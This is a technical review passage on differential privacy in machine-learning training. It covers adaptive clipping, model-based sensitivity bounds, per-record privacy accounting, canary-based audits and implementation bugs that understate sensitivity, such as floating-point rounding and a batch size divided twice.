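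Andrew and colleagues tested the method on six federated tasks against the best of five fixed bounds, chosen in hindsight. Clipping to the median did about as well on five tasks. On the sixth, which used Stack Overflow data, it scored 51.5 against 56.1, because that task favoured very heavy clipping. The method's main benefit is therefore less tuning rather than higher accuracy, which is useful because typical update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the tasks. The tests used noise multipliers of at most 0.1, far too low for strong privacy with 100 clients. Andrew and colleagues argue that the results would carry over to larger groups with more noise. For the Stack Overflow tasks, they estimate that 8,550 clients per round from a population of a million would give ε = 5.

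Google had mixed results with the median rule on its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) used the same step size, and the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Starting from a small C avoids very large noise at the beginning, but accuracy then takes longer to improve. Once the estimate had settled, the team could fix C at 5. They still recommend the method for finding a good fixed value, since the best value varies widely between models.

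Some later methods change how the curator estimates the quantile. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) builds a noisy histogram of gradient lengths in every round and reads off the chosen percentile, so the bound doesn't need many rounds to adjust. The bound depends on the current batch only through these noisy counts, and the curator can add their privacy loss to the total. The importance-sampling method of Wei and Xiao also releases noisy statistics about the gradients, and they describe the added privacy loss as small.

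*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets the bound C from the lengths of the updates that clients upload. It argues that the guarantee holds because clipping bounds each client's contribution. However, the threshold itself can leak information unless the uploads already carry enough noise when the server measures them. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) adjusts the bound by round and by layer. On one regression task, it needed an ε of about 0.1 to match the accuracy of static clipping at an ε of 0.4. That comparison is fair only if the stated ε covers the choice of every threshold. *PAC-DP* (2026) objects that existing adaptive methods lack a principled analysis linking the threshold to ε.

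### Bounds built into the model

A curator can also limit gradients by restricting the model. In an ordinary network, it is impractical to find R(θ), the length of the longest gradient that any admissible record could produce. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) uses networks for which an upper bound on R(θ) is easy to calculate.

The gradient's length can be bounded in a network built from Lipschitz layers. A layer is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most K times that distance. The network's inputs must also have a maximum length, and the loss must have a maximum slope with respect to the network's output. A program works forwards through the network to bound the length of each layer's input, then backwards to bound the slope of the loss with respect to each layer's output. For a layer that only multiplies its input by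 a matrix, the product of these two bounds limits the length of that layer's part of the gradient.

In a network of three such layers with K = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and a loss with slope at most 1, each layer's part of the gradient has length at most 1, so the whole gradient has length at most √3, or about 1.7. With K = 3, each part can reach length 9 and the whole gradient 15.6. With 20 layers, the bound is about 5 billion for K = 3 and below 0.00001 for K = ½, where the network can barely learn. Béthune and colleagues therefore keep K at 1, where the bound grows only with the square root of the number of layers. After each noisy update, the program adjusts the parameters to satisfy the constraint again. This adjustment is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

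The bound can still be loose late in training, when gradients have shrunk. Béthune and colleagues suggest clipping the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, which has far fewer entries than the gradient with respect to the parameters. They suggest setting the clipping threshold with Andrew and colleagues' quantile method, at the 90th percentile or higher to limit bias.

On nine tabular datasets, Béthune and colleagues' method scored higher than DP-SGD on two, the same on one and lower on six. Most differences were about a point or less, but their method scored 82.2 to DP-SGD's 90.0 on one dataset and 75.1 to 66.8 on another. They shuffled the data but calculated ε as if the draws were independent, so the stated ε may be too low. Their method is faster than clipping every record separately, because the time needed to adjust the parameters doesn't grow with batch size.

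The restrictions rule out many standard designs. *StraightDP* (2026) notes that standard attention, which language models use to combine information from different words, is not Lipschitz. It instead limits the size of the values inside a transformer. This alone improved ordinary private training, and the improvement was larger when more noise was added.

*Sensitivity analysis in differentially private machine learning using hybrid automatic differentiation* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for the length of the gradient before training begins. The curator can then find its maximum over every allowed input and parameter value. For the one-parameter model with gradient 2x(wx − y), where inputs x range from 0 to 2 and answers y from 0 to 10, the maximum is 40 if w stays between 0 and 5. The curator can use 40 throughout, or recalculate the maximum in each round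 at the current w. At w = 2.5 the maximum is 20, so that round needs half the noise.

Recalculating the bound requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, which Ziller and colleagues say does not scale. They estimated that preparing the formula alone would take about 60 hours on one processor core for a network with 2.5 million parameters. The time grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a network with 25 million would take about eight months.

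Any such bound holds only if the program enforces its assumptions. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* derives a bound S for its diffusion model and notes that if S is below the clipping threshold C, clipping never happens and the sensitivity is at most S. The derivation assumes limits on the inputs, on the slope of the loss and on how much the model's components can stretch their inputs. A curator could set C equal to S and keep clipping, which would change nothing unless the derivation is wrong, in which case it would still protect the records.

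### Noise that follows the size of the output

Hendrikx and colleagues call their method for letting noise grow with the length of the output the relative Gaussian mechanism. Its full condition is

‖f(D) − f(D′)‖² ≤ η²‖f(D)‖² + R², for all neighbours D and D′,

where η limits the relative change, and R allows for a fixed change when the output is close to zero. The noise has variance γ‖f(D)‖² plus a constant that covers R. For example, if R = 0, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001, the noise is 1% of the output's length and one record moves the output by at most 0.1% of it. This is like a noise multiplier of 10.

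The proof bounds the Rényi divergence between the two Gaussian outputs. One part of the bound comes from the shift in the centre, and the other is the loss from differing noise levels, which more noise can't remove. For small η, the two parts are proportional to

η²/γ and 4η²d,

where d is the number of entries in the output. In the example, the first term is 0.01, and with 2,500 entries the second is 0.01 as well. Using the noise level this way then raises ε from about 0.7 to 1.0 at δ = 0.00001.

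With a million entries, keeping the second term at 0.01 would require η to be about 0.00005, so one record could change the output by at most 0.005% of the output's length. A sum over many similar gradients might satisfy this early in training, but later the gradients increasingly cancel out, and each record becomes larger relative to the sum. The constant part of the noise then has to mask most of a record's effect. For training on random batches, the condition must also hold for every batch, which Hendrikx and colleagues acknowledge can be demanding.

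### Abstract Gradient Sampling

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, calculate how far the trained model itself could move if some records changed. Their method, Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS), runs several training steps without noise, releases one noisy model, and can then continue training from that model. The noise depends on smooth sensitivity, the upper bound on local sensitivity that changes slowly between neighbouring datasets.

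The calculation comes from *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to certify how much changes to the data can affect training. For a chosen k, the method finds a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and changing up to k records cannot move the trained model outside these limits. Together, the limits form a box called an envelope.

Training starts from a known model, so the envelope starts as a single point. Suppose the model has one parameter, starting at 0, and the program clips each gradient to between −1 and 1. The gradients in a full batch are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.4. If one record can change, the average could fall as low as 0.08, by replacing 0.6 with −1, or rise as high as 0.56, by replacing 0.2 with 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to −0.04 on the real data, and the envelope for k =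 1 runs from −0.056 to −0.008. With 5,000 records in the same proportions, the envelope would be 1,000 times narrower.

In the next step, the gradients depend on where the model is in the envelope, so the program bounds each record's gradient over the whole envelope before repeating the calculation. It can compute these bounds quickly with interval arithmetic, or it can solve an exact optimisation problem, which takes longer but gives narrower envelopes.

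To turn the envelopes into a noise level, Ghitu and Wicker consider a dataset that differs from the real one in k records. Its model lies in the envelope for k, and the model for any of its neighbours lies in the envelope for k + 1. If these envelopes run from L to U and from L′ to U′ for some parameter, that parameter can differ between the two models by at most

max(U′ − L, U − L′).

Adding this up over all parameters gives Aₖ, a bound on local sensitivity after k changes. In the example, A₀ is 0.032. The bound on smooth sensitivity is the largest value of e^(−βk) · Aₖ over all k.

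Ghitu and Wicker's privacy argument has a gap. To save time, they compute envelopes for fewer than ten values of k, and for each k they skip, they use the envelope for the next larger computed k. The result is still an upper bound, but it can change too much between neighbouring datasets. Suppose they compute k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a jump in sensitivity is four changes away from D and five away from its neighbour D′. The shortcut places the jump at k = 3 for D and at k = 5 for D′. The noise levels can then differ by a factor of e^(2β), although the proof allows only e^β. Dividing β by the largest spacing between computed values of k, in this case 4, would fix this but require more noise.

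The curator adds Laplace noise to each parameter for an (ε, δ) guarantee, or Cauchy noise for a pure one. Once the noisy model is public, training can continue from it, with the envelope shrunk back to a single point. Each release uses part of the privacy budget, but the steps between releases don't, because nobody sees them.

### How Abstract Gradient Sampling compares with DP-SGD

Ghitu and Wicker's two main tests use very small models. For MNIST, they reduced each of 28,596 images of the digits 0 to 4 to eight numbers and trained a classifier with 45 parameters. For IMDB, they used a frozen language model to turn each of 20,000 film reviews into a list of numbers, reduced each list to eight numbers, and trained a classifier with 18 parameters. In both tests, AGS released the model only once, after 1,000 steps on the full dataset.

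They compared AGS with several versions of DP-SGD:

- **DP-SGD tuned for accuracy** won in every test and nearly matched non-private accuracy at ε = 1.
- **DP-SGD with the same training settings as AGS and exact accounting** also nearly matched non-private accuracy at ε = 1. This comparison covers only (ε, δ) guarantees.
- **DP-SGD with the same settings and basic composition**, which simply adds up ε over the steps, generally lost to AGS from about ε = 2. For the pure guarantee on MNIST, it lost from ε = 5.

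The wins therefore depend on weak accounting for DP-SGD. For 1,000 full-batch steps with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, basic composition requires about 30 times as much noise as exact accounting. Ghitu and Wicker's theorems on when AGS beats DP-SGD also use basic composition for DP-SGD, and they assume a model with one parameter or a strongly convex loss. With the pure guarantee, AGS came close to non-private accuracy only at ε = 15 on MNIST and ε = 5 on IMDB, because Cauchy noise has heavy tails.

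AGS also did well on an artificial dataset of 200 points, with nine parameters. For (ε, δ) guarantees, it beat DP-SGD with the same settings at ε = 5 and above, and led by more than 20 percentage points at ε = 20. Those values of ε give little protection, and this comparison also used basic composition.

Restarting gave lower accuracy than releasing once. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on census records from 30,222 people, dividing 300 training steps among 1 to 256 releases. At ε = 10, accuracy fell from about 82% to below 78% with four releases. The same drop took 16 releases at ε = 50 and 64 at ε = 150. Always guessing the more common answer would be 74.6% accurate.

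A more promising use is to privatise only the last part of a larger model. Ghitu and Wicker adapted a language model with DP-SGD to tell positive from negative sentences, then trained an 18-parameter classifier on top of it with AGS. The combination came within 4 percentage points of the non-private accuracy of 94.3%. Adapting the whole model with DP-SGD did better in most settings, but the combination did better with 10,000 training sentences.

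Larger models are difficult mainly because they have more parameters. Aₖ adds up how far each parameter could move, and smoothing helps any function less when its output is long. For the pure guarantee in the IMDB test, with only 18 parameters and ε = 1, β is about 0.028, so smoothing multiplies the sensitivity of a dataset 100 records away by about 0.06. The envelopes also widen as they pass through nonlinear layers, and computing them takes about four times as long as ordinary training for each value of k.

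### Comparing what the methods use and what they cost

| Method | What sets the noise level | Cost in privacy or noise | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The round number | None | Loses accuracy if gradients don't follow the schedule |
| Adaptive clipping | Noisy counts of gradient lengths | Often below 1% more noise | Can start badly; clipping to the median shortens about half of the updates |
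| Bound built into the model | The model's design and its current public parameters | None | Restricts the model or takes long calculations |
| Relative Gaussian mechanism | The exact length of the private output | A privacy loss that grows with the number of entries and that more noise can't remove | Needs proof that one record changes the output only slightly |
| Abstract Gradient Sampling | Envelopes computed from the private data | Heavier noise, which grows with the number of parameters | Many times the computation of ordinary training |

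For a large network, adaptive clipping is the most practical way to adjust the bound to the private data, because its noisy count adds the same privacy loss however many parameters the model has. The relative Gaussian mechanism and Abstract Gradient Sampling use much more detailed information, but their privacy loss grows with every number they release, so they suit short outputs such as a table of average salaries or the last layer of a model.

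## How far below the worst case is the influence of a real example?

DP-SGD with fixed noise gives every record the same stated ε. That ε is calculated for a record whose gradient has length C in every round, whatever the model. Many real records have shorter gradients, so the same noise hides them better. Researchers have estimated how much better by calculating a separate privacy loss for each record, by retraining models with one record changed, and by attacking trained models.

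### One record in one dataset

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) narrows the guarantee to one dataset D and one record x. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-per-instance private for that pair if the usual inequality holds, in both directions, between D and D with x added or removed.

A related notion, individual privacy, measures the privacy loss of a fixed record in the worst dataset that could surround it. For a noisy sum the two notions agree, because a record's contribution doesn't depend on the other records. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) gives the Rényi privacy loss of order α as αg²/(2s²) for a record that adds a vector of length g to a sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. If a record's clipped gradient has length C/10, its loss is a hundredth of the worst case.

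Thudi and colleagues extend this to random batches by putting the record's own gradient length in place of C in the standard formula. At order 2, with sampling rate q, the loss in one round is

ln(1 + q²(e^(g²/s²) − 1)).

With q = 0.01 and s = 1, the loss is about 0.00017 for a gradient of length 1 and 0.000001 for a gradient of length 0.1, or 170 times smaller. With s = 0.5, the shorter gradient's loss is about 1,300 times smaller than the longer one's, so a shorter gradient reduces the loss by a larger factor when there is less noise.

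### Adding up one record's loss over a run

A record's gradient length in round 500 depends on the current model, which depends on the noise added in the first 499 rounds. The model might fit the record quickly in one run but not in another. Standard composition assumes the worst possible model in every round, so its bound on the gradient length is again the clipping threshold C.

Feldman and Zrnic prove a less wasteful rule, in which the curator adds up the record's losses along each possible run and takes the largest total. Thudi and colleagues point out that this may not help with ordinary DP-SGD. If a run could reach a bad model in every round, however unlikely that is, the largest total equals the standard bound, and trial runs can't rule out such a run.

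Their own theorem averages over runs instead. If D is the record's Rényi loss in a given round, that round contributes

ln(average of e^(p(a − 1)D)) / (p(a − 1))

to the total. For a run of n rounds they set p = 3n. The order a equals α in the last round and rises slightly for each earlier one, so that a − 1 is up to 40% larger in the first round. If D is the same in every run, the formula gives D. The first rounds can therefore count for more than under standard composition, because Rényi loss grows with the order and gradients are still long. A record benefits only if its gradients shorten soon enough to make up for this.

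The average gives a lot of weight to runs with high loss. Suppose α = 8 and the worst-case loss over the whole run is 2, spread evenly over the rounds. In one run out of ten, a record has the worst-case loss in the last round, and in the other nine it has none. The formula gives 95% of the worst case, while a plain average would give 10%. If only one run in a million had the worst-case loss, the formula would still give 67%.

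Thudi and colleagues estimated these averages from ten training runs, which would probably miss anything that rare. They report narrow confidence intervals and argue that a few runs are enough. But the exponent in their formula for the number of runs needed has the wrong sign, and with the sign corrected, that number grows exponentially with the privacy loss. Their figures are therefore better as evidence about typical runs than as proof of an upper limit.

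### Which records benefit

The experiments used a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, C = 1 and usually a stated ε of 10. For the whole-run analysis on MNIST, Thudi and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting parameters and calculated losses for 100 images. They report an ε more than ten times smaller than the stated one for some records.

They also calculated single-round losses for 500 images at the start, middle and end of training. At the start, most records had losses at or near the worst case. Later, a long tail of records had losses many times smaller. On CIFAR-10, batch size made little difference.

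Records that the model classified correctly had smaller privacy losses on average than those it misclassified, and the gap was widest at the end of training. Confident, correct predictions produce small gradients, which may also explain why extra noise did not always help. For the MNIST records with the least influence, privacy loss fell further below the standard bound when training used less noise, presumably because the model fitted them sooner.

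### A separate account for each record

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add up each record's privacy losses over a single training run. To save time, they measure every record's gradient length only three times per pass through the data and round it to the nearest hundredth of the clipping threshold C. In a check on 1,000 records, the results correlated almost perfectly with exact calculations.

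| Dataset | Average ε | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

On CIFAR-10, ε ranged from 1.0 to the worst-case value of 7.8. About 35% of records reached the worst case, compared with 3% on MNIST. The median CIFAR-10 record had an ε only 14% below the worst case, so tenfold gains are far from typical on a harder task. The results also depend on the clipping bound C, because a lower bound clips more gradients to the same length.

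Records with a higher final loss generally had a higher ε. Cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest accuracy, had an average ε 44% higher than automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy. In a test of predicting gender from photographs of faces, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest accuracy. The people for whom a model works worst may therefore also have the weakest privacy.

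Thudi and colleagues object that this method treats the intermediate models as fixed, although DP-SGD produces them at random, so the same record could lose much more privacy in another run. The definition that Yu and colleagues use is also flawed because it fixes the exact sequence of earlier models. With continuous noise, any exact sequence has probability zero, so the privacy inequality holds trivially for every ε. The figures from Yu and colleagues describe one run and are not a privacy guarantee for the training method.

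Feldman and Zrnic obtain a real guarantee with a privacy filter that keeps a separate total for each record and, instead of stopping the run, leaves out any record that would go over budget. Whether a record takes part depends only on its own data and earlier noisy outputs, so adding one person never changes which other records take part. Everyone gets the same guarantee, but records with short gradients can contribute for longer. With full batches, a budget that allows 100 rounds at gradient length 1 allows 10,000 rounds at length 0.1.

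The drawback is that the records the model fits worst tend to be removed first, so later rounds train on an easier dataset. Feldman and Zrnic note a similar problem for a platform that counts how many users take part in various activities. If each user can affect at most s counts, the noise depends on s and not on how many counts the platform publishes. But the platform leaves out users who have reached this limit, so the counts are accurate only while few users have reached it.

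Tran and colleagues describe Rényi accounting as the state of the art when privacy settings depend on earlier outputs. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) proposes tracking the privacy loss of the outputs that actually occurred, which may be much smaller than the worst case for each round. The filter then has to account for the decision to stop, which can also leak information.

### How far one record moves a trained model

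Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured influence directly. They trained models without clipping or added noise on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, using the same random seed for both, and measured the distance between the final parameters. They ran between 9,800 and 25,700 experiments for each combination of dataset and model type.

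For logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, earlier work had proved a bound of 2kLη/B on this distance, where k is the number of passes through the data, L is the maximum gradient length, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size.

| Dataset | Proven bound | Largest observed change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planes and birds | 0.314 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s | 0.252 | 0.059 |
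| Adult (income from census data) | 0.164 | 0.036 |
| Forest (tree cover from map data) | 0.063 | 0.020 |

The bound was between 3 and 5.5 times the largest observed change. These measurements include a record's indirect effect on later gradients, which an analysis of single rounds leaves out. But they can only show that the sensitivity is at least as large as the largest observed change, because Hyland and Tople compared real records and did not search for the replacement that would change the model most.

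Hyland and Tople also tested neural networks with 511 to 817 parameters, for which they had no proven bound. The largest parameter changes from changing one record were between 3.3 and 7.7, about 80 to 165 times those for logistic regression on the same data. Changing the random seed usually moved the parameters further than changing a record did. In a few cases one record had an effect comparable to the seed's, and Hyland and Tople suspect that these records appeared near the start of training.

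They suggest counting the randomness of ordinary training towards the noise that privacy requires. For the neural networks, this would give very little protection. Even if the randomness is Gaussian, as they assume, their calculated ε is above 40.

### Attacks on chosen and ordinary data

An audit estimates how much a training method leaks by attacking it. The auditor trains many models, half of them with an extra record called a canary, and tries to tell which models had it. A common test is whether the model's loss on the canary is unusually low. If the attack detects the canary with probability t and gives a false alarm with probability f, then

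ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

For example, an attack that detects half of the canaries with a 5% false-alarm rate shows that ε is at least about 2.3.

The number of models limits what an audit can prove. With 200 models of each kind, even an attack that makes no mistakes can show only that ε is at least about 4, with 95% confidence. Auditors therefore often extrapolate by assuming that the errors follow the pattern of a Gaussian mechanism. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut and another in its main results, but warns that such shortcuts can inflate the estimates. The resulting figures are therefore not proven lower bounds.

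Audits can measure a privacy loss close to the stated ε if the attacker has enough control. Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2021 and 2023 by letting the attacker choose the canary's gradient directly. According to Modi and colleagues, later audits reached similar results with attackers who saw only the final model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) notes that one line of work used worst-case starting parameters to get tight results without looking inside the model.

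*Beyond Membership* (2025) audited datasets built to be as revealing as possible when one record replaces another. The measured leak matched the bound for the replace relation and exceeded the bound for add-or-remove. The add-or-remove guarantee allows a larger ε for replacements, so this result does not contradict it. On natural datasets, canaries became less effective as the sampling rate fell, especially when the attacker could choose only the record and not its gradient.

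Because some datasets and canaries reach the bound, no better analysis can lower it for every dataset while the observer stays equally powerful. On ordinary datasets, simple attacks usually find much less. Modi and colleagues audited small networks with a stated ε of 10:

| Canary | Audited ε, CIFAR-10 | Audited ε, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Real image with the wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 3.03 |
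| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports even lower figures, using a method that needs only one training run per audit. With random canaries and training from scratch, the audited ε was about 0.15 at a stated ε of 8 and 0.08 at a stated ε of 1. Canaries optimised for the attack gave higher estimates at the larger values of ε.

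A low audit result could mean that the record leaks little or that the attack is weak. The per-record calculations suggest that many ordinary records leak less than the worst case. But the audits by Modi and colleagues in the table used only the final model, while the stated ε also covers an observer who sees every update.

Modi and colleagues also tested a filter whose results show why a low audited ε should be interpreted with care. After each pass through MNIST or CIFAR-10, the filter dropped the five records in each class with the largest gradients. It removed 8–10% of the data over the whole run, and the audited ε in the table fell to zero in four of the six cases. They then attacked the filter with two groups of canaries whose gradients cancelled each other out. When the filter removed one group, the other group's gradients were no longer cancelled, and the audited ε for the canaries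 as a group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This attacker could choose gradients directly, and attempts to do the same with ordinary inputs failed.

### Why low figures do not justify less noise

The average ε on CIFAR-10 is 5.9, below the stated value of 7.8. If a curator lowered the noise until the average reached 7.8, the 35% of records already at 7.8 would probably exceed it. Lower noise might shorten some of their gradients, but the curator could not guarantee that in advance.

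Feldman and Zrnic warn that a low individual privacy loss is not a formal guarantee, because it depends on the record's sensitive value. A noise level based on individual losses could reveal information in the same way as noise scaled to the batch maximum.

A curator can safely calculate the figures for internal use if they don't affect what the curator releases. Thudi and colleagues contrast this with using the figures to drop the least private records and retrain. In that case, the choice of records depends on private data, so the curator has to limit how much one person can affect that choice.

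The filter of Modi and colleagues meets this condition. It scores each record using only that record and the current private model, then drops a fixed number of the highest-scoring records. Suppose one dataset has records with scores of 5, 4 and 3, and its neighbour has one more record, with a score of 6. Dropping the highest-scoring record from each leaves scores of 4 and 3 in the first and 5, 4 and 3 in the second, so they still differ in one record. The stated ε therefore stays the same, and the filter doesn't let the curator reduce the noise.

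Publishing the figures needs similar care. Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only their own ε, which the curator can calculate from that person's record and the privately trained models. The curator can also publish noisy summaries. For MNIST, the noisy average was 0.681, compared with 0.686 without noise, and publishing it used an extra ε of 0.1.

Low figures for current records don't show how much influence an unusual record would have if it joined later. They can also go out of date when people leave. If many people with similar records ask a curator to delete their data, and the curator retrains the model, a record that was typical may become an outlier. Yu and colleagues warn that deletions can weaken privacy for those who remain, and that groups with a high ε may request deletion more often.

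## What happens when the stated bound is smaller than the true one?

If the stated sensitivity bound is too low, the privacy guarantee is false, and the only visible sign may be a result that looks unusually accurate. A bound that is too high reduces accuracy, but the guarantee still holds. When the true sensitivity is c times the stated one, Laplace noise meant to guarantee ε guarantees only the weaker cε, and Gaussian noise with a multiplier of σ protects only as well as a multiplier of σ/c. For σ = 7 and c = 7, an observer's best success rate at guessing whether a record was included rises from 53% to 69%.

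### Sums on a computer

The sensitivity of a sum is easy to prove for exact numbers, but computers round numbers. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) showed that rounding can make one record's influence on a sum hundreds or thousands of times larger than the proof allows. Every library of ready-made privacy code they studied set its noise using the proof for exact numbers.

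The following example uses their construction with 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common format that stores about seven significant digits. Between about 8.6 and 17 billion, the numbers that this format can store are 1,024 apart. Suppose a dataset has 1,025 values, all between 8,389,120 and 8,389,121. Under the replace relation, the sum has a sensitivity of 1. If the first 1,024 values are all at the lower limit, the computer adds them up exactly. The total then depends on the last value:

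| Last value | Exact total | Total the computer stores |
|---|---|---|
| 8,389,120 | 8,598,848,000 | 8,598,847,488 |
| 8,389,121 | 8,598,848,001 | 8,598,848,512 |

The first exact total lies halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down. The second is just past halfway, so it rounds up. Changing one record by 1 therefore changes the stored total by 1,024. At a stated ε of 0.5, the Laplace noise has a scale of 2, so the actual ε for these two datasets is 1,024 / 2 = 512.

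Summation methods that limit the buildup of rounding errors don't solve this problem, because a single rounding is enough to cause it. Integers avoid rounding but can overflow. In many programs, adding 1 to the largest unsigned 32-bit integer, 4,294,967,295, gives 0, so one record can move the total from one end of its range to the other. The order of the records matters too, because floating-point addition can give different totals when the same numbers are added in a different order.

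Casacuberta and colleagues attacked several libraries, including Google's and IBM's, at a stated ε of 0.5 or 1. In one experiment they identified the correct dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. The datasets were artificial, but an analyst who can write their own queries could produce similar ones from real records. The query would give everyone a value the analyst chose, except for one target, whose value would depend on a private fact about them. Casacuberta and colleagues suspect that a specially written loss function could allow a similar attack on DP-SGD. Because training often uses low-precision numbers, the attack might work even with a small dataset.

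In the example, the curator can fix the problem by subtracting 8,389,120 from every value before summing. The total is then at most 1,025, and storable numbers near that size are about 0.0001 apart. After adding noise, the curator adds back 1,025 times 8,389,120, which is post-processing because the number of records is public under the replace relation.

Other repairs suit other cases:

- To prevent overflow, the program can check in advance that the number of records times the largest value fits the format. If the number of records is private, it can ignore any records beyond a fixed count.
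- To remove the effect of order, it can shuffle the records at random before adding.
- To avoid floating-point sums altogether, it can convert each value to a whole number of small units, add those, and add the noise before converting back.

Casacuberta and colleagues told the libraries' maintainers about the problem before publishing, and all of them indicated that they were working on it.

Programmers also make simpler mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reports an audit of 12 libraries that found 13 privacy violations, several caused by understated sensitivities. In IBM's library, the linear regression code calculated one sensitivity from a variable's lower limit and ignored its upper limit. With a lower limit of 0, the stated sensitivity could be 0, in which case the code would add no noise.

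The auditing tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random draws. It makes the second run reuse the noisy outputs of the first, so that later steps start from the same point. Then it compares each quantity before the program adds noise, and checks whether the two runs differ by more than the stated sensitivity. One such difference proves that the bound is wrong, but the tool can miss violations that occur only on datasets the auditors didn't try. They found no violations in JAX Privacy, the library that calculates the sensitivity of a clipped sum for its users.

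### A batch size counted twice

Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with published code, reportedly reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at a stated ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001, far better than earlier methods. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) showed that the true ε was above 2.79, at least 13 times the stated value.

Their canary was an image of a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever the model's loss on it was below 2.64. This rule flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. They put the probability that their lower bound on ε was wrong at less than one in ten billion. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the stated ε with 99% confidence,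 and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The mistake was dividing by the batch size of 4,096 twice. Training software usually averages the loss over the batch, so each record's gradient is already divided by 4,096 before the program clips it. One record can therefore change the averaged gradient by the full clipping bound. The code assumed that clipping came before averaging and divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

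The method clips the error signal that training passes back through each layer, but this had no effect at the network's output layer. One record's signal there has a length of at most about 1.4, which averaging reduces to 0.00035, well below the clipping bound of 0.01. But the noise was set for a signal no longer than 0.0000024, so one record's signal could be about 140 times longer than the bound used to set the noise.

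Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check. By the triangle inequality, the gradient of a batch can't be longer than the batch size times the stated sensitivity. The published code failed this check. Its developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

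DP-SGD programs commonly divide the summed gradients by a batch size after adding noise, as Chua and colleagues note in *How Private are DP-SGD implementations?* (2024). The usual privacy calculation covers the noisy sum but not the division. Wang and colleagues analyse what happens when the divisor differs between neighbouring datasets in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. Lebeda and colleagues had raised the problem earlier but not quantified it.

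Suppose that a program divides by the actual number of records in the batch. Without Alice there are B records, and the noise on each entry of the average has a standard deviation of σC/B. If she joins the batch, it is σC/(B + 1), which is smaller by a fraction of about 1/B. As with noise scaled to the batch maximum, a small fractional difference h in the noise level adds about nh² to the average privacy loss, where n is the number of parameters. Here that comes to about

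n/B².

For a million parameters and a batch of 1,000, the average loss from the divisor is about 1, and raising σ does not reduce it. Alice's change to the sum causes an average loss of at most 0.5 when σ = 1 and at most 0.005 when σ = 10.

The table shows how often an observer could pick the right dataset from the noise level alone, after one round and starting from even odds. The figures apply when Alice joins the batch if she is in the dataset, and the observer knows this and which other records are in the batch.

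| Parameters | Batch size | n/B² | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,010 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | practically always |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 53% |

The leak becomes serious when the number of parameters approaches the square of the batch size.

Many programs instead divide by the expected batch size, qN, where N is the number of records in the dataset. If Alice joins the dataset, the divisor becomes q(N + 1). The noise level then changes by a fraction of about 1/N, so the loss is about n/N² per round. This is much smaller than n/B², but it occurs in every round, even when Alice isn't in the batch.

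### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues measure privacy by how often an observer must miss Alice's presence for a given rate of false alarms. Sampling the batches makes this hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers assume the observer also knows which records were in the batch. A guarantee against this stronger observer also holds against an ordinary one, but it may understate how much privacy Alice has against the ordinary observer.

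For the expected batch size, this guarantee provably vanishes as the number of parameters grows with the dataset fixed. At any false-alarm rate above zero, the guaranteed miss rate falls to zero. For the actual batch size, the limit corresponds to an observer who detects Alice whenever she is in the batch and guesses otherwise, except when nobody else is in the batch. The guarantee for the noisy sum does not depend on the number of parameters, so with enough parameters it is stronger than the analysis of the averaged output can support.

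This calculation proves an actual violation only when the sampling rate q is 1. Every record then takes part, so the observer learns nothing new from the extra information and the calculation is exact. For lower sampling rates, Wang and colleagues call the violation "potential".

With the expected batch size, the leak can also be real at lower rates. If a model has many more parameters than the dataset has records, the gradients have no component in most directions, so the output there is pure noise. An observer who knows the gradients can measure that noise without knowing which records were in the batch.

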